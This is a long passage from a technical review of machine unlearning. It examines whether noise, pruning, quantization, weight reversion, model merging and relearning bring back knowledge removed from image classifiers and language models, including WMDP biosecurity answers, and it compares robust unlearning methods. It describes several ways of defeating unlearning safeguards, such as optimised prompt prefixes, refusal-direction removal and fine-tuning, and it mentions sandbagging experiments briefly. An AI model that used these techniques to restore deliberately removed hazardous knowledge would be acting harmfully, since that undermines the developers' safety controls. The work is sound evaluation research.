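In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) connected these paths with relearning in small image classifiers, where retraining takes little enough compute to give an exact reference. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and then unlearned 500 of the images. They chose atypical images, such as unusual aeroplanes, because a retrained model recognises typical images even when they were left out of its training.

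The retrained model got fewer than half of the atypical aeroplanes right, and several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on them to about 50%. But after ten more passes of training on only the retain set, which excludes these aeroplanes, the unlearned models' accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed the same.

To investigate why some unlearned models relearn more easily than others, Siddiqui and colleagues interpolated between the original model and each of the others, averaging both the weights and the stored statistics of the normalisation layers. Accuracy dipped between the original and the retrained model, which indicates a barrier. They found no barrier between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, which was among the models that relearned most easily. SCRUB pushes outputs away from the original's on the forget set and keeps them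 close on the retain set. Two methods that penalise large weights resisted relearning better, and their models did have barriers.

The barrier to the retrained model is weaker evidence than it looks. The two networks started from the same weights but were trained separately, and Crisostomi's review of this literature suggests that networks become reliably connected only if they also share the early part of training. Two networks trained separately on all 50,000 images might therefore also have a barrier between them. The experiment lacks the control needed to check this, a second original model trained on the same data in a different order.

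Siddiqui and colleagues found that the length of $\Delta$ predicted resistance to relearning better than the barrier did. SCRUB and the other easily reversed methods had moved the weights only a short way, while the more resistant methods had moved them further. They also designed a method to create a barrier, which it did without moving the weights far, but it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them a long way.

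Unlike with language models, rounding the weights of these classifiers did not restore their ability to recognise the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forget set held steady until precision fell to about 8 bits, and then the network collapsed. In most cases the collapsed network scored 100% on the forget set, but only because it labelled every image an aeroplane.

The link with distance is also much weaker in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared it with relearning across 30 unlearned models on TOFU, all of which still worked. The rank correlation between the length of $\Delta$ and the amount relearned was −0.36 overall and only −0.17 for the three-billion-weight models. (A value of −1 would mean that models that had moved further always relearned less.) Without the pruning method that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues designed themselves, it was −0.10. Two standard methods show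 how little distance can explain:

| Model size | Method | Length of $\Delta$ | Extraction strength after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | NPO | 0.75 | 0.126 | 0.331 |
| 1B | RMU | 0.77 | 0.105 | 0.742 |
| 3B | NPO | 1.51 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| 3B | RMU | 1.49 | 0.054 | 0.755 |

(These are averages over three sizes of forget set, and the relearning data included both forget-set and retain-set examples.)

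Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that which weights moved matters more. Their alternative measure is based on whether the largest changes fall on weights that are more active on forget-set text than on retain-set text. Further training on retain-set text barely changes such weights, because the update to a weight is proportional to its input. The measure had a correlation of −0.78 with relearning. It does not explain the table, though, since RMU scores as slightly more robust than NPO at both sizes. The researchers acknowledge that the measure distinguishes only coarsely between methods that change all the weights a little.

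The results of a reversion test should include the length of $\Delta$ beside the curve, but not as a measure of robustness. The dose $r$ is a fraction of the change, so two models with identical curves may have moved very different distances.

### When a partly reverted model is better

Some researchers search the same line for a better unlearned model, with results that seem to conflict. In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) searched it on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training images to forget. For all three unlearning methods they tested this way, no point between the original and the unlearned model was better than the unlearned model. They attribute this to loss barriers that a straight line cannot avoid.

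A simpler reason, suggested by their own figures, is that the three unlearned models had forgotten too little, and moving them back toward the original could only make that worse. These models got 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.1% of the forget set wrong, while the retrained model got 10.5% wrong.

Language models often have the opposite problem, which is that unlearning goes too far. Yang and colleagues found that stronger models often lie inside the triangle whose corners are the original model and two unlearned models. As the weights moved away from the original, the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse, even though the training loss kept improving. Moving the weights slightly back toward the original can then restore utility with little loss of forgetting.

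A better balance does not mean that the forgetting survived. Yang and colleagues score a model by

$$100\sqrt{f^2 + (1-k)^2}$$

where $f$ and $k$ are extraction strength on the forget and retain sets, and lower is better. Take a hypothetical unlearned model with $f = 0.05$ and $k = 0.5$, which scores 50. If reversion takes it to $f = 0.15$ and $k = 0.75$, the score improves to 29 while extraction strength on the forget set triples.

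### Merging as accidental reversion

Reversion is useful as a diagnostic but not as an attack. It is weak evidence of what the unlearned weights contain, because the answers may come from the original model's weights. Reversion also happens by accident when people merge an unlearned model with others. Merging is common, and Crisostomi puts the share of merged models on one popular public leaderboard at roughly 30%.

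The most direct route back toward the original weights starts when someone adapts an unlearned model to a specialised task and finds that it has lost general skills. They then average its weights with those of the public original to recover those skills. *ORBIT* (2026) describes such averaging as a simple way to reduce forgetting after fine-tuning, and Crisostomi cites language models adapted to animal sounds and to robotics that regained their ability to follow instructions this way. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models keep more of the base model's knowledge when the fine-tuned changes are given less weight. If the base model predates unlearning, that knowledge includes the forget set.

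Averaging a model's weights with the original model's does not always restore what the model has lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) merged Qwen2.5 Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained further on code, with its base model, and this did not reduce forgetting. The researchers suspect the merge failed because the two models' weights had drifted unusually far apart. Most unlearning runs move the weights only a little, so drift is unlikely to stop averaging from restoring the unlearned answers.

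Merging with a sibling, another fine-tuned descendant of the original, is harder to predict. If the sibling gets weight $w$, the merge is reversion with $r = w$, plus $w$ times the sibling's own change $\Delta'$. No published study appears to have measured how many forgotten answers such a merge brings back. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that knowledge held by only one of the merged models degrades quickly, which could hinder or help recovery. If unlearning removed the answers, only the sibling still holds them, and they might not survive the merge. If unlearning merely suppressed them, both models hold them and only the unlearned model has the suppression, so the suppression might degrade instead.

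A tester can measure this by merging the same sibling separately with the unlearned, original and retrained models at several values of $w$. The tester can then compare the unlearned model's merge with plain reversion at $r = w$, where any difference comes from $\Delta'$.

People also merge unlearned models with each other, which seems fairly safe when both have forgotten the same material. On TOFU, Cheng and Amiri found almost no change in forget quality along straight paths between the weights of two runs of NPO, GradDiff or reversed training that differed only in random seed. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little and reports a good balance.

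Averaging models that have forgotten different things is riskier. Averaging $n$ of them multiplies each model's weight changes by $1/n$, so every forget set undergoes reversion with $r = 1 - 1/n$. With five models, $r$ is 0.8, and the token in the log-odds example would return to a probability of 0.95 if the other four changes had no effect on it. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) merges image generators that have each unlearned a different concept, using a method that keeps only the largest changes from each model before averaging. Whether this prevents the dilution depends on how the method averages weights that only one model changed. The tester should therefore score the merged model on each forget set separately.

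## What the dose-response curves show and do not show

As the dose increases, recovery usually grows steadily, rises and then falls, jumps at one dose, or stays flat until the model collapses. Each of these curve shapes fits a particular explanation of the forgetting, but general damage or the scoring method can also produce it.

### Reading the shape

A steady rise suggests that no dose is safe, because each further disturbance brings back more answers. But a steady loss of utility can produce the same curve if the plotted score includes utility, as the aggregate score in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* does. Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If each answer returns abruptly, but the doses at which different answers return are evenly spread, average recovery climbs in nearly a straight line.

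When recovery rises and then falls, as in the one-billion-weight NPO model that peaked at 20% sparsity, the perturbation probably undid the forgetting at a lower dose than it took to damage the model. If the original model has also lost answers at the peak dose, the peak understates how much forgetting the perturbation undid, so the tester should compare it with the perturbed ceiling. A single high point may be luck, so the doses on either side should also show some recovery.

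Recovery in the 8B pruning project, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, jumped between 10% and 20% sparsity for GradDiff and RMU. A sudden step like this suggests that many answers depend on one mechanism that fails at a threshold, but it can also come from the probability scale, from always picking the most likely token, or from rounding. On multiple-choice questions, it can also come from the model collapsing to a single letter. A broken model that always picks B will score 30% if B is the right answer to 30% of the questions. Counting how often the model picks each letter reveals this collapse, and shuffling the options removes its effect on the score.

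A curve that stays flat until the model collapses means that the unlearned answers did not return while the model still worked. Fan, Wang and colleagues' benchmark study includes an example from the Harry Potter task in MUSE, where an RMU model scored 24.4 on forget-set questions at full precision, 24.1 at 8 bits and 8.2 at 4 bits. Its retain-set score fell from 59.6 to 55.8 and then to 25.8, so 4-bit rounding damaged the model instead of reviving the answers. The test included no precision between 8 and 4 bits, so it could have missed a peak there.

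The curve will also be flat if there was little forgetting to undo. For this reason, the small compression project *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning* excluded a GradDiff model that had barely forgotten. Cheng and Amiri found a related pattern on paths between pairs of unlearned models. The largest barrier fell from 18.1 for a 1B model forgetting 1% of TOFU to zero for an 8B model forgetting 10%, but unlearning quality also got worse.

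### What recovery implies about the unlearned weights

The main inference from noise and pruning tests has three premises:

1. The perturbation brings in no information about the forget set.
2. The unlearned model's score rises by more than the scores of control models that never held the answers.
3. The tester's own choices, such as picking the best dose, cannot account for the rise.

If all three hold, the information must have come from the unlearned weights.

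The first premise holds by construction for independent noise and magnitude pruning. The random numbers have nothing to do with the answers, and magnitude pruning uses only the unlearned weights. Write $A$ for the answers and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(A; \theta_d) \le I(A; \theta_u)$$

so the perturbed weights cannot contain more information about the answers than the unlearned weights did. The score can still rise, because a perturbation may make existing information easier for the model to use.

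This premise does not hold for reversion, because reversion mixes in the original weights, which contain the answers. Its curve therefore shows how behaviour changes as the weights move from the unlearned model toward the original, but not how much knowledge remained in the unlearned model.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many other tests of unlearning may also supply answers. One of their examples is an attack that optimises a 100-token prefix and puts it in front of every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prefix can carry about 1,500 bits. The attack reached nearly 55% accuracy on fewer than 1,300 biosecurity questions, and they estimate that encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix might therefore have supplied those answers.

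That estimate is too high, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. Reaching accuracy $p$ on $n$ four-option questions takes roughly

$$n\left[p\log_2\frac{p}{0.25} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{0.75}\right]$$

bits, or about 380 here. This makes the concern stronger, since the prefix has room for almost four times as much. But the attack optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, so it had little opportunity to learn the other answers. One possible route is a term in its objective that pulls the unlearned model's activations toward the original's.

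Feng and colleagues also show why the second premise needs controls. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy improved on held-out questions even though the fictional authors are supposed to be unrelated, so the benchmark must contain patterns that help a model guess. A perturbation might happen to push an unlearned model toward those patterns, and perturbing the retrained model would show how much they help.

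The retrained control does not rule out the possibility that unlearning itself added the answers. Unlearning uses the forget set, so $\Delta$ may contain information about them. A model that picks the right option only 5% of the time on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, must contain information about which option is correct. If a perturbation reversed the model's tendency to avoid that option, accuracy would rise even if the model had never learned the answers in its original training. To check, the tester can run the same unlearning method on the retrained model and then perturb the result. If the answers appear there too, unlearning probably added them.

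Any answer that noise or magnitude pruning recovers was already available to anyone who had the unlearned model's weights, because neither method adds relevant information. That is what matters to a developer who releases weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that changing a model's weights produces a new model, so it does not test the old one. The objection is right that recovery does not show what the unlearned network computes when it runs undisturbed. Activation patching is better suited to that question.

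### Chance and the choice of dose

A model guessing on 400 four-option questions has an expected accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} = 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. If a tester tries 500 independent noise draws and reports the best, luck alone will add about 6.6 points on average. The best draw would exceed 33% about one time in twenty. Noisy versions of the same model often give the same answers, so the real gain from luck is usually smaller. In the sandbagging experiments, the best of 500 noisy versions of an ordinary model improved its score by at most 14%.

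Choosing one of 500 candidates supplies at most $\log_2 500$, or about 9 bits. That is enough for a gain of 6.6 points, or about 26 of 400 questions, because the choice only has to find a draw that happens to be slightly better overall. By the formula above, this takes about 6 bits. Specifying the answers to all 400 four-option questions would take 800 bits, and 9 bits would specify only four or five of them exactly.

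Larger gains quickly become impossible to explain this way:

| Accuracy on 400 questions | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 31.6% | 6 |
| 40% | 31 |
| 60% | 158 |
| 100% | 800 |

Reaching 40% by luck would take at least two billion draws. Selection therefore cannot explain a large recovery, but it can easily explain a five-point one. The count of candidates should reflect every choice the tester made using forget-set scores. Trying 10 noise levels, 5 draws and 32 layers gives 1,600 candidates, or almost 11 bits.

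The simplest remedy is to choose the dose on half the questions and report the score on the other half. With 200 questions in each half, the best of 500 guessing models will gain about 9 points by luck on the first half, but nothing on average on the second. Scoring on only half the questions raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.1. The tester can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. On TOFU, the questions should be split by author, because questions about the same author are related.

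Comparing the same questions before and after the perturbation also helps. Suppose 40 of the 400 answers change, 28 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, for a gain of 4 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the standard error of the gain would be $\sqrt{40}/400$, or 1.6 points, so a gain this large is unlikely to be chance. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 3 points and make the same gain look consistent with chance. This comparison is valid only if the dose was chosen without looking at those questions.

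### What a failure to recover can rule out

Even if the tested perturbations do not recover the answers, other methods may. Noise rarely moves the weights toward the original model, and pruning may leave most of $\Delta$ in place.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* changes only the prompt and always takes the model's most likely next token. Emphasising key words in the question recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as repeated random sampling did. Such prompts could therefore recover answers from a model even if no weight perturbation does.

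*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports different results for the same models depending on the attack. Optimised prompts had a success score of 1.0 on NPO models for all three concepts tested. Putting examples in the prompt changed the score by at most 0.08, so a tester who tried only that attack would have found little. However, the base model scored zero with optimised prompts, so the 1.0 may measure something other than recovered knowledge.

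A null result is more useful when it comes with an upper bound on recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project posted on LessWrong, removed the direction linked to refusal from a model unlearned with a variant of RMU. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points. Removing matched and random control directions had no effect either. For a model that had lost 32.5 points, as Zephyr did under RMU, that bound would mean recovering at most about 4% of the loss. The project could run the test properly on only this checkpoint, partly because several others were too damaged.

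### Comparing doses across perturbations

A noise level of 0.001, a sparsity of 20% and a reversion of 0.5 have no obvious common scale. There are three useful ways to compare them, and they can rank the same perturbations differently.

The simplest measure of dose is the distance the weights move, divided by the length of $\Delta$. Another is the share of $\Delta$ that the perturbation undoes, measured by the projection $r_{\text{eff}}$. For pruning, $r_{\text{eff}}$ is close to the share of $\Delta$ that lies in the pruned weights if unlearning moved small weights toward zero about as often as away from it.

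The next table gives both for an NPO model with 1.2 billion weights and a $\Delta$ of length 1.07. It assumes that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, that the tester prunes all of them together, and that $\Delta$ is spread evenly across them.

| Perturbation | Distance, as a multiple of $\Delta$'s length | Share of $\Delta$ undone |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 32 | about 0.001, in either direction |
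| Pruning, 20% sparsity | 42 | 0.2 |
| Reversion, $r = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The noise moves the weights almost as far as the pruning does and much farther than the reversion does, but the pruning undoes about 200 times as much of $\Delta$ as the noise. Plotting recovery against the share of $\Delta$ undone can help explain why answers return. If the pruning and reversion curves coincide, losing part of $\Delta$ is probably enough to bring answers back. If pruning recovers much more at the same share, the disturbance to the other weights must matter too.

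Fragility is best judged by how much utility the model loses before the answers return. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compare unlearning methods using a sensitive measure of this loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-word predictions and the original model's on 128 Wikipedia passages. They stop unlearning once the average exceeds 0.01. They found this measure less noisy than the loss on the retain set. A perturbation test should instead compare the perturbed model with the unlearned model before the perturbation.

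Methods can do different amounts of damage at the same divergence. When Sondej and colleagues raised the divergence limit to 0.3, their own method's MMLU score fell to 0.494, from 0.713 for the original model. The other methods stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 at every limit. A tester should therefore report a task score along with the divergence.

### Whether perturbation tests predict relearning

Recovery under noise or pruning implies that information about the answers is still in the weights, so further training should be able to bring them back. None of the studies discussed here reports a model that recovered under perturbation but resisted relearning. However, models often relearn answers that perturbation did not revive, so a model that passes a perturbation test may still fail a relearning test.

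Siddiqui and colleagues found that, in the image classifiers they studied, training on the retain set restored almost all of the forgotten accuracy, but rounding the weights restored none before the network collapsed. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable to rounding because these models have far more weights, so unlearning needs to change each one only slightly. If so, a rounding test mainly measures how much unlearning changed each weight.

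Fan and colleagues found the same mismatch in Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, so a higher score means less forgetting.

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After quantization | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| After training on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After training on sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After training on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.53 | 0.36 |
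| After relearning on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The quantization results did not predict how relearning would affect either model. RMU withstood training on unrelated tasks much better than NPO, but it recovered more after relearning on the forget set. NPO had damaged the model so badly that it scored zero on GSM8K, so some of its recovery may have come from regaining the ability to answer questions. However, mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught it biosecurity.

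The effect of quantization also depends on the benchmark. In the same study, 4-bit rounding raised an NPO model's forget-set score on the Harry Potter task from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, an NPO model based on Llama-3-8B stayed at 0.28 at every precision. Fan and colleagues conclude that removing specific content is less stable than removing hazardous knowledge. Alternatively, the WMDP run may have changed the weights too much for rounding to reverse the unlearning. NPO left that model with an MMLU score of 0.46, compared with 0.60 for RMU, which suggests that NPO altered the model more heavily.

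*RepSelect* compares attacks of different strengths on the same models. Its method, also called RepSelect, avoids changing the model in directions that forget-set text shares with ordinary text. The figures below are the average probability, in percent, of each token of the correct answer for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biosecurity.

| Attack | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
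| 8-bit rounding | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Training on unrelated text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Training on biology web text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on text similar to the forget set | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |

In the raw scores, no attack was stronger than training on similar text, as Sondej and colleagues conclude. Relative to the original model, however, 4-bit rounding undid much more of NPO's small effect than that training did. NPO was 2.3 points below the original before any attack, and the gap was 0.7 after rounding and 2.0 after training. RepSelect stayed more than 12 points below the original under every attack in the table, so it was more robust than NPO in both the perturbation and relearning tests.

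How much a model relearns also depends on the data it is trained on, so a perturbation test might predict the increase from one training set and not from another. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues trained their three-billion-weight RMU model on both the retain set and the forget set, its extraction strength rose to 0.755. It rose only to 0.123 with the retain set alone and to 0.139 with the forget set alone.

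Their finding that where the weights change matters more than how much they change helps explain why the tests disagree. If forgetting depends on weights that are inactive on retain-set text, it could survive training on that text and still fail under magnitude pruning, which selects weights regardless of activity. Distance from the original model is especially misleading for noise, because large random changes increase the distance while destroying the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used collapsed models of this kind as controls, and these scored as the most robust on the distance measure.

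A search for the most harmful small change to the weights falls between random noise and full relearning. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for making models forget, tests this kind of attack on image classifiers that had unlearned a class. The attack is a form of relearning, because it trains the model on examples of the class while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of where they started. It restored accuracy on the class almost to its earlier level in models unlearned with reversed training. A model unlearned by fine-tuning on the retain set alone stayed close to the retrained model when the distance limit was 0.4. These results don't show what random noise would do if it moved the weights the same distance.

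The review also gives a theorem that uses noise tests to limit what a directed change could recover. The tester adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the unlearned weights many times and records the scores. Now suppose someone shifts the weights by any vector of length at most $\eta$ and then adds the same kind of noise. With probability at least $q$, the score will be no higher than the quantile of the recorded scores at

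$$\bar q = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $q = 0.9$ and $\eta = \sigma$, this is the 98.9th percentile, which a few hundred draws can estimate.

For a language model, the guarantee covers only very small weight changes. With $\sigma = 0.001$, it applies to shifts of length 0.001, while the distance from the NPO model in the dose table back to the original is 1.07. Extending the guarantee to $\eta = 3\sigma$ would require the 99.999th percentile and more than 100,000 draws. Covering that full distance with $\eta = \sigma$ would require noise of about 1 per weight, which would destroy the model.

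A direct test would measure the dose at which recovery begins in many unlearned models, put the same models through relearning, and compare the two rankings. It would need a fair number of models because even with 30, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, roughly the correlation that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found between distance and relearning.

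## Unlearning methods trained to withstand perturbation

If forgetting is fragile for a particular reason, removing that reason should make recovery increase less with the size of the perturbation. Methods for robust unlearning can therefore be used to test explanations for recovery. Some flatten the loss around the unlearned weights, others move the weights further from the original model, and one adapts unlearning to pruned models. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested these methods against relearning and rounding.

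### Flattening the loss around the unlearned weights

Write the usual unlearning objective as $F(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$, with $F$ for the forgetting loss, $R$ for the retain loss and $\lambda$ for the balance between them. A low $F$ at one point in weight space guarantees nothing about nearby points. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimises the worst forgetting loss within a small radius $\rho$:

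$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} F(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

To a first approximation, the worst shift $\delta$ points along the gradient of $F$. Each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction, computes the gradient of $F$ there, and applies it to the unshifted weights along with the ordinary retain gradient. Using the shifted gradient roughly minimises $F + \rho\|\nabla F\|$, so it penalises steepness.

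Randomized smoothing replaces the worst shift with an average over Gaussian noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2)}\big[F(\theta+\delta)\big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Smoothing adds about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H_F)$ to the forgetting loss $F$, by the curvature expansion for noise, where $H_F$ is the Hessian of $F$. In reversed training, $F$ is the negative of the prediction loss on the forget set, so smoothing steers the model away from weights where noise would lower that prediction loss on average. Smoothing should flatten a noise curve more than any of the other remedies.

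Fan and colleagues tested both versions against relearning on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where the original Zephyr model scores 64%. The table shows accuracy after one pass of training on 20 or 60 forget-set examples.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples | 60 examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 42% |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 41% |
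| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 57% |

SAM cut NPO's recovery fraction from 45% to 11% with 20 examples, but only from 97% to 76% with 60. All the NPO models also fall below the usual utility cut-off, given that the original model scores 58% on MMLU. RMU kept nearly all of its utility, but SAM improved its resistance by only three or four points.

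The radius may be too small to matter much against perturbations of the size testers use. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, while Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured RMU's weight change in the same model at a length of 4.7. The objective therefore protects only about the first 0.2% of the distance back to the original weights. Noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ would move the weights by about 85, or 8,500 times the radius.

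On the Harry Potter task, a larger radius made NPO with SAM more resistant to relearning but reduced the model's utility. After relearning, word-for-word recall was 67.5 for NPO alone, 58.4 with SAM at $\rho = 0.01$, and 53.0 with SAM at $\rho = 0.1$. Between those two radii, the retain-set score fell from 35.5 to 23.9, compared with 67.0 for the original model. The paper says that the larger radius prevents effective forgetting, but both SAM models scored zero on the forget set before relearning.

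The closest thing to a noise test is a set of plots showing how prediction loss on the forget set changes as the weights move away from the unlearned model in two random Gaussian directions. Near the unlearned weights, the loss changes sharply under plain NPO and much more gradually under the smoothed versions. This supports the idea that noise could weaken NPO's forgetting. But the plots don't show whether the model answers correctly, and a very high loss can fall a long way before it gets anything right.

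### Limiting the damage to utility

Flattening the loss need not cost as much utility as it did for NPO. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, stop pushing once the model has forgotten enough. With $L$ for the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, their method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta_r\|\le\rho_r} R(\theta+\delta_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta_f\|\le\rho_f} L(\theta+\delta_f)\ge\alpha$$

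The constraint requires the forget-set loss to stay above a floor $\alpha$ even after the small shift that would help recovery most. A multiplier controls the strength of the forgetting updates. It grows while the loss is below the floor and shrinks once the loss is above it. The updates stop when the multiplier reaches zero.

On WMDP, SAUL kept an MMLU score of 54.2%, compared with 41.4% for the SAM method of Fan and colleagues at nearly the same level of forgetting. When forgetting 1% of TOFU, SAUL scored 72.8 on a combined measure of correct answers outside the forget set, compared with 81.9 for the original model. It scored 66.0 without the sharpness terms, 57.3 without the floor, and 61.2 without either. Sharpness-aware training therefore hurt utility by itself and helped only when combined with the floor.

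The forgetting target in these TOFU comparisons was a ROUGE score of about 0.03. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on the fictional authors, so the target is well below what a retrained model would probably score. Choi and colleagues tested paraphrased questions but report no relearning or weight perturbation tests. They warn that stability under small weight changes does not imply resistance to recovery attacks.

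### Simpler optimizers

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, leave the objective alone and change the optimizer, the procedure that turns the loss into weight updates. One option is signAdam, a version of the standard optimizer Adam that keeps only the sign of each update, so that every weight moves by the same amount. Another is a zeroth-order optimizer, which estimates the gradient of the whole objective $f$ by comparing its value at randomly shifted weights:

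$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Here the $u_i$ are $q$ random directions and $\mu$ is the size of the shift. On average, this estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, so it is related to randomized smoothing. A hybrid method alternates blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps.

The next table shows word-for-word recall of the MUSE forget sets after NPO unlearning and 4-bit rounding. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending from four options, measures general ability before rounding.

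| Optimizer | Books: recall | Books: HellaSwag | News: recall | News: HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.3 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 56.2 |
| Adam | 48.5 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 52.4 |
| Adam with SAM | 30.0 | 29.7 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| Adam with randomized smoothing | 34.5 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 53.0 |
| signAdam | 30.7 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 53.9 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.2 | 44.7 | 17.3 | 50.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 28.4 | 8.4 | 49.7 |

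The hybrid's HellaSwag score is close to the guessing rate of 25%, so its zero on the books task may reflect a loss of general ability rather than robustness. The zeroth-order model kept more general ability but had forgotten less even before rounding, when its recall was 20.7. Its retain-set score was only 36.6, and rounding cut that to 21.1.

SignAdam's result on the news task is more convincing. The SignAdam model's recall rose from 0.7 to 14.4, while the Adam model's returned almost exactly to the rounded original's level. General ability stayed close to the original's.

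Lang and colleagues attribute the improvement to optimizers that tolerate noise and so settle in regions that are harder to disturb. A larger weight change could also explain it. SignAdam moves a weight by the full learning rate even when successive gradients disagree, whereas Adam then takes smaller steps. The zeroth-order and hybrid runs also used learning rates of up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, against at most $10^{-5}$ for the others. If rounding revives answers by erasing small changes, bigger steps alone would help. Comparing optimizers at the same length of $\Delta$ would separate the two explanations.

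These methods add little computing time. On the books task, NPO took 19 minutes with Adam, 22 with the hybrid and 36 with SAM.

### Averaging unlearned models

The weight-averaging row in the relearning table comes from averaging checkpoints saved every five steps near the end of a single unlearning run. Weight averaging gave the best MMLU score of the NPO variants and resisted light relearning almost as well as SAM.

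Averaging models along a path between separate unlearning runs extends this idea. Cheng and Amiri found that forget quality barely changes along such paths, which suggests that the averaged model would still forget. Their finding is weaker evidence that it would withstand a perturbation, because averaging also shortens the weight change, and rounding could then erase more of that change. For example, if two runs produce changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.5 between them, their average is 13% shorter than either.

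### Moving further from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues turned their finding about distance and relearning into three methods, which they tested on image classifiers:

- **Weight Distortion** adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight of the original model, then trains on the retain set.
- **Weight Dist Reg** trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original, minimising $R(\theta) - c\,\|\theta-\theta_o\|$ for some positive constant $c$.
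- **Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT)** trains on the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the current and original weights, on both retain-set and forget-set images.

After Weight Distortion, the classifier recognised 46% of the atypical forget-set images, and more training on the retain set raised this only to 59%. With the best comparison method, plain training on the retain set with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), recognition rose from 42% to 66%. Weight Distortion also works quickly. After a single pass of unlearning, recognition recovered to only 61%, while the weight-decay method had produced no forgetting.

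Weight Distortion lowered accuracy on new images, scoring 86.0% after unlearning and 89.6% after the relearning attack. The weight-decay model scored 93.8% after one pass, when it still recognised every forget-set image, so the original model probably scored about the same. Across all the methods, those that resisted relearning best had the lowest test accuracy.

Noise can deepen forgetting here, even though it might revive answers in a noise test, because the two procedures start from different models and use different amounts of noise. A noise test adds a little noise to an unlearned model, which may break the mechanism that hides the answers before it damages the answers themselves.

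Weight Distortion starts with the original model, which has no such mechanism, and adds enough noise to damage all of its knowledge. Training on the retain set then restores what that data supports. Much of the damage to knowledge of atypical forget-set images remains, because noise cannot add information about the forget set and the retain set contains little about such images. With very little noise, there would be almost no damage to repair, and the forget-set knowledge would stay in place. The same training on an already unlearned model would amount to a relearning attack.

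Weight Distortion would be hard to transfer to language models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is about as large as a typical weight, and Tice and colleagues found that models became incoherent above 0.01. The classifiers could recover because their retain set was 99% of the original training data. To recover a language model the same way, a developer would have to repeat much of pretraining.

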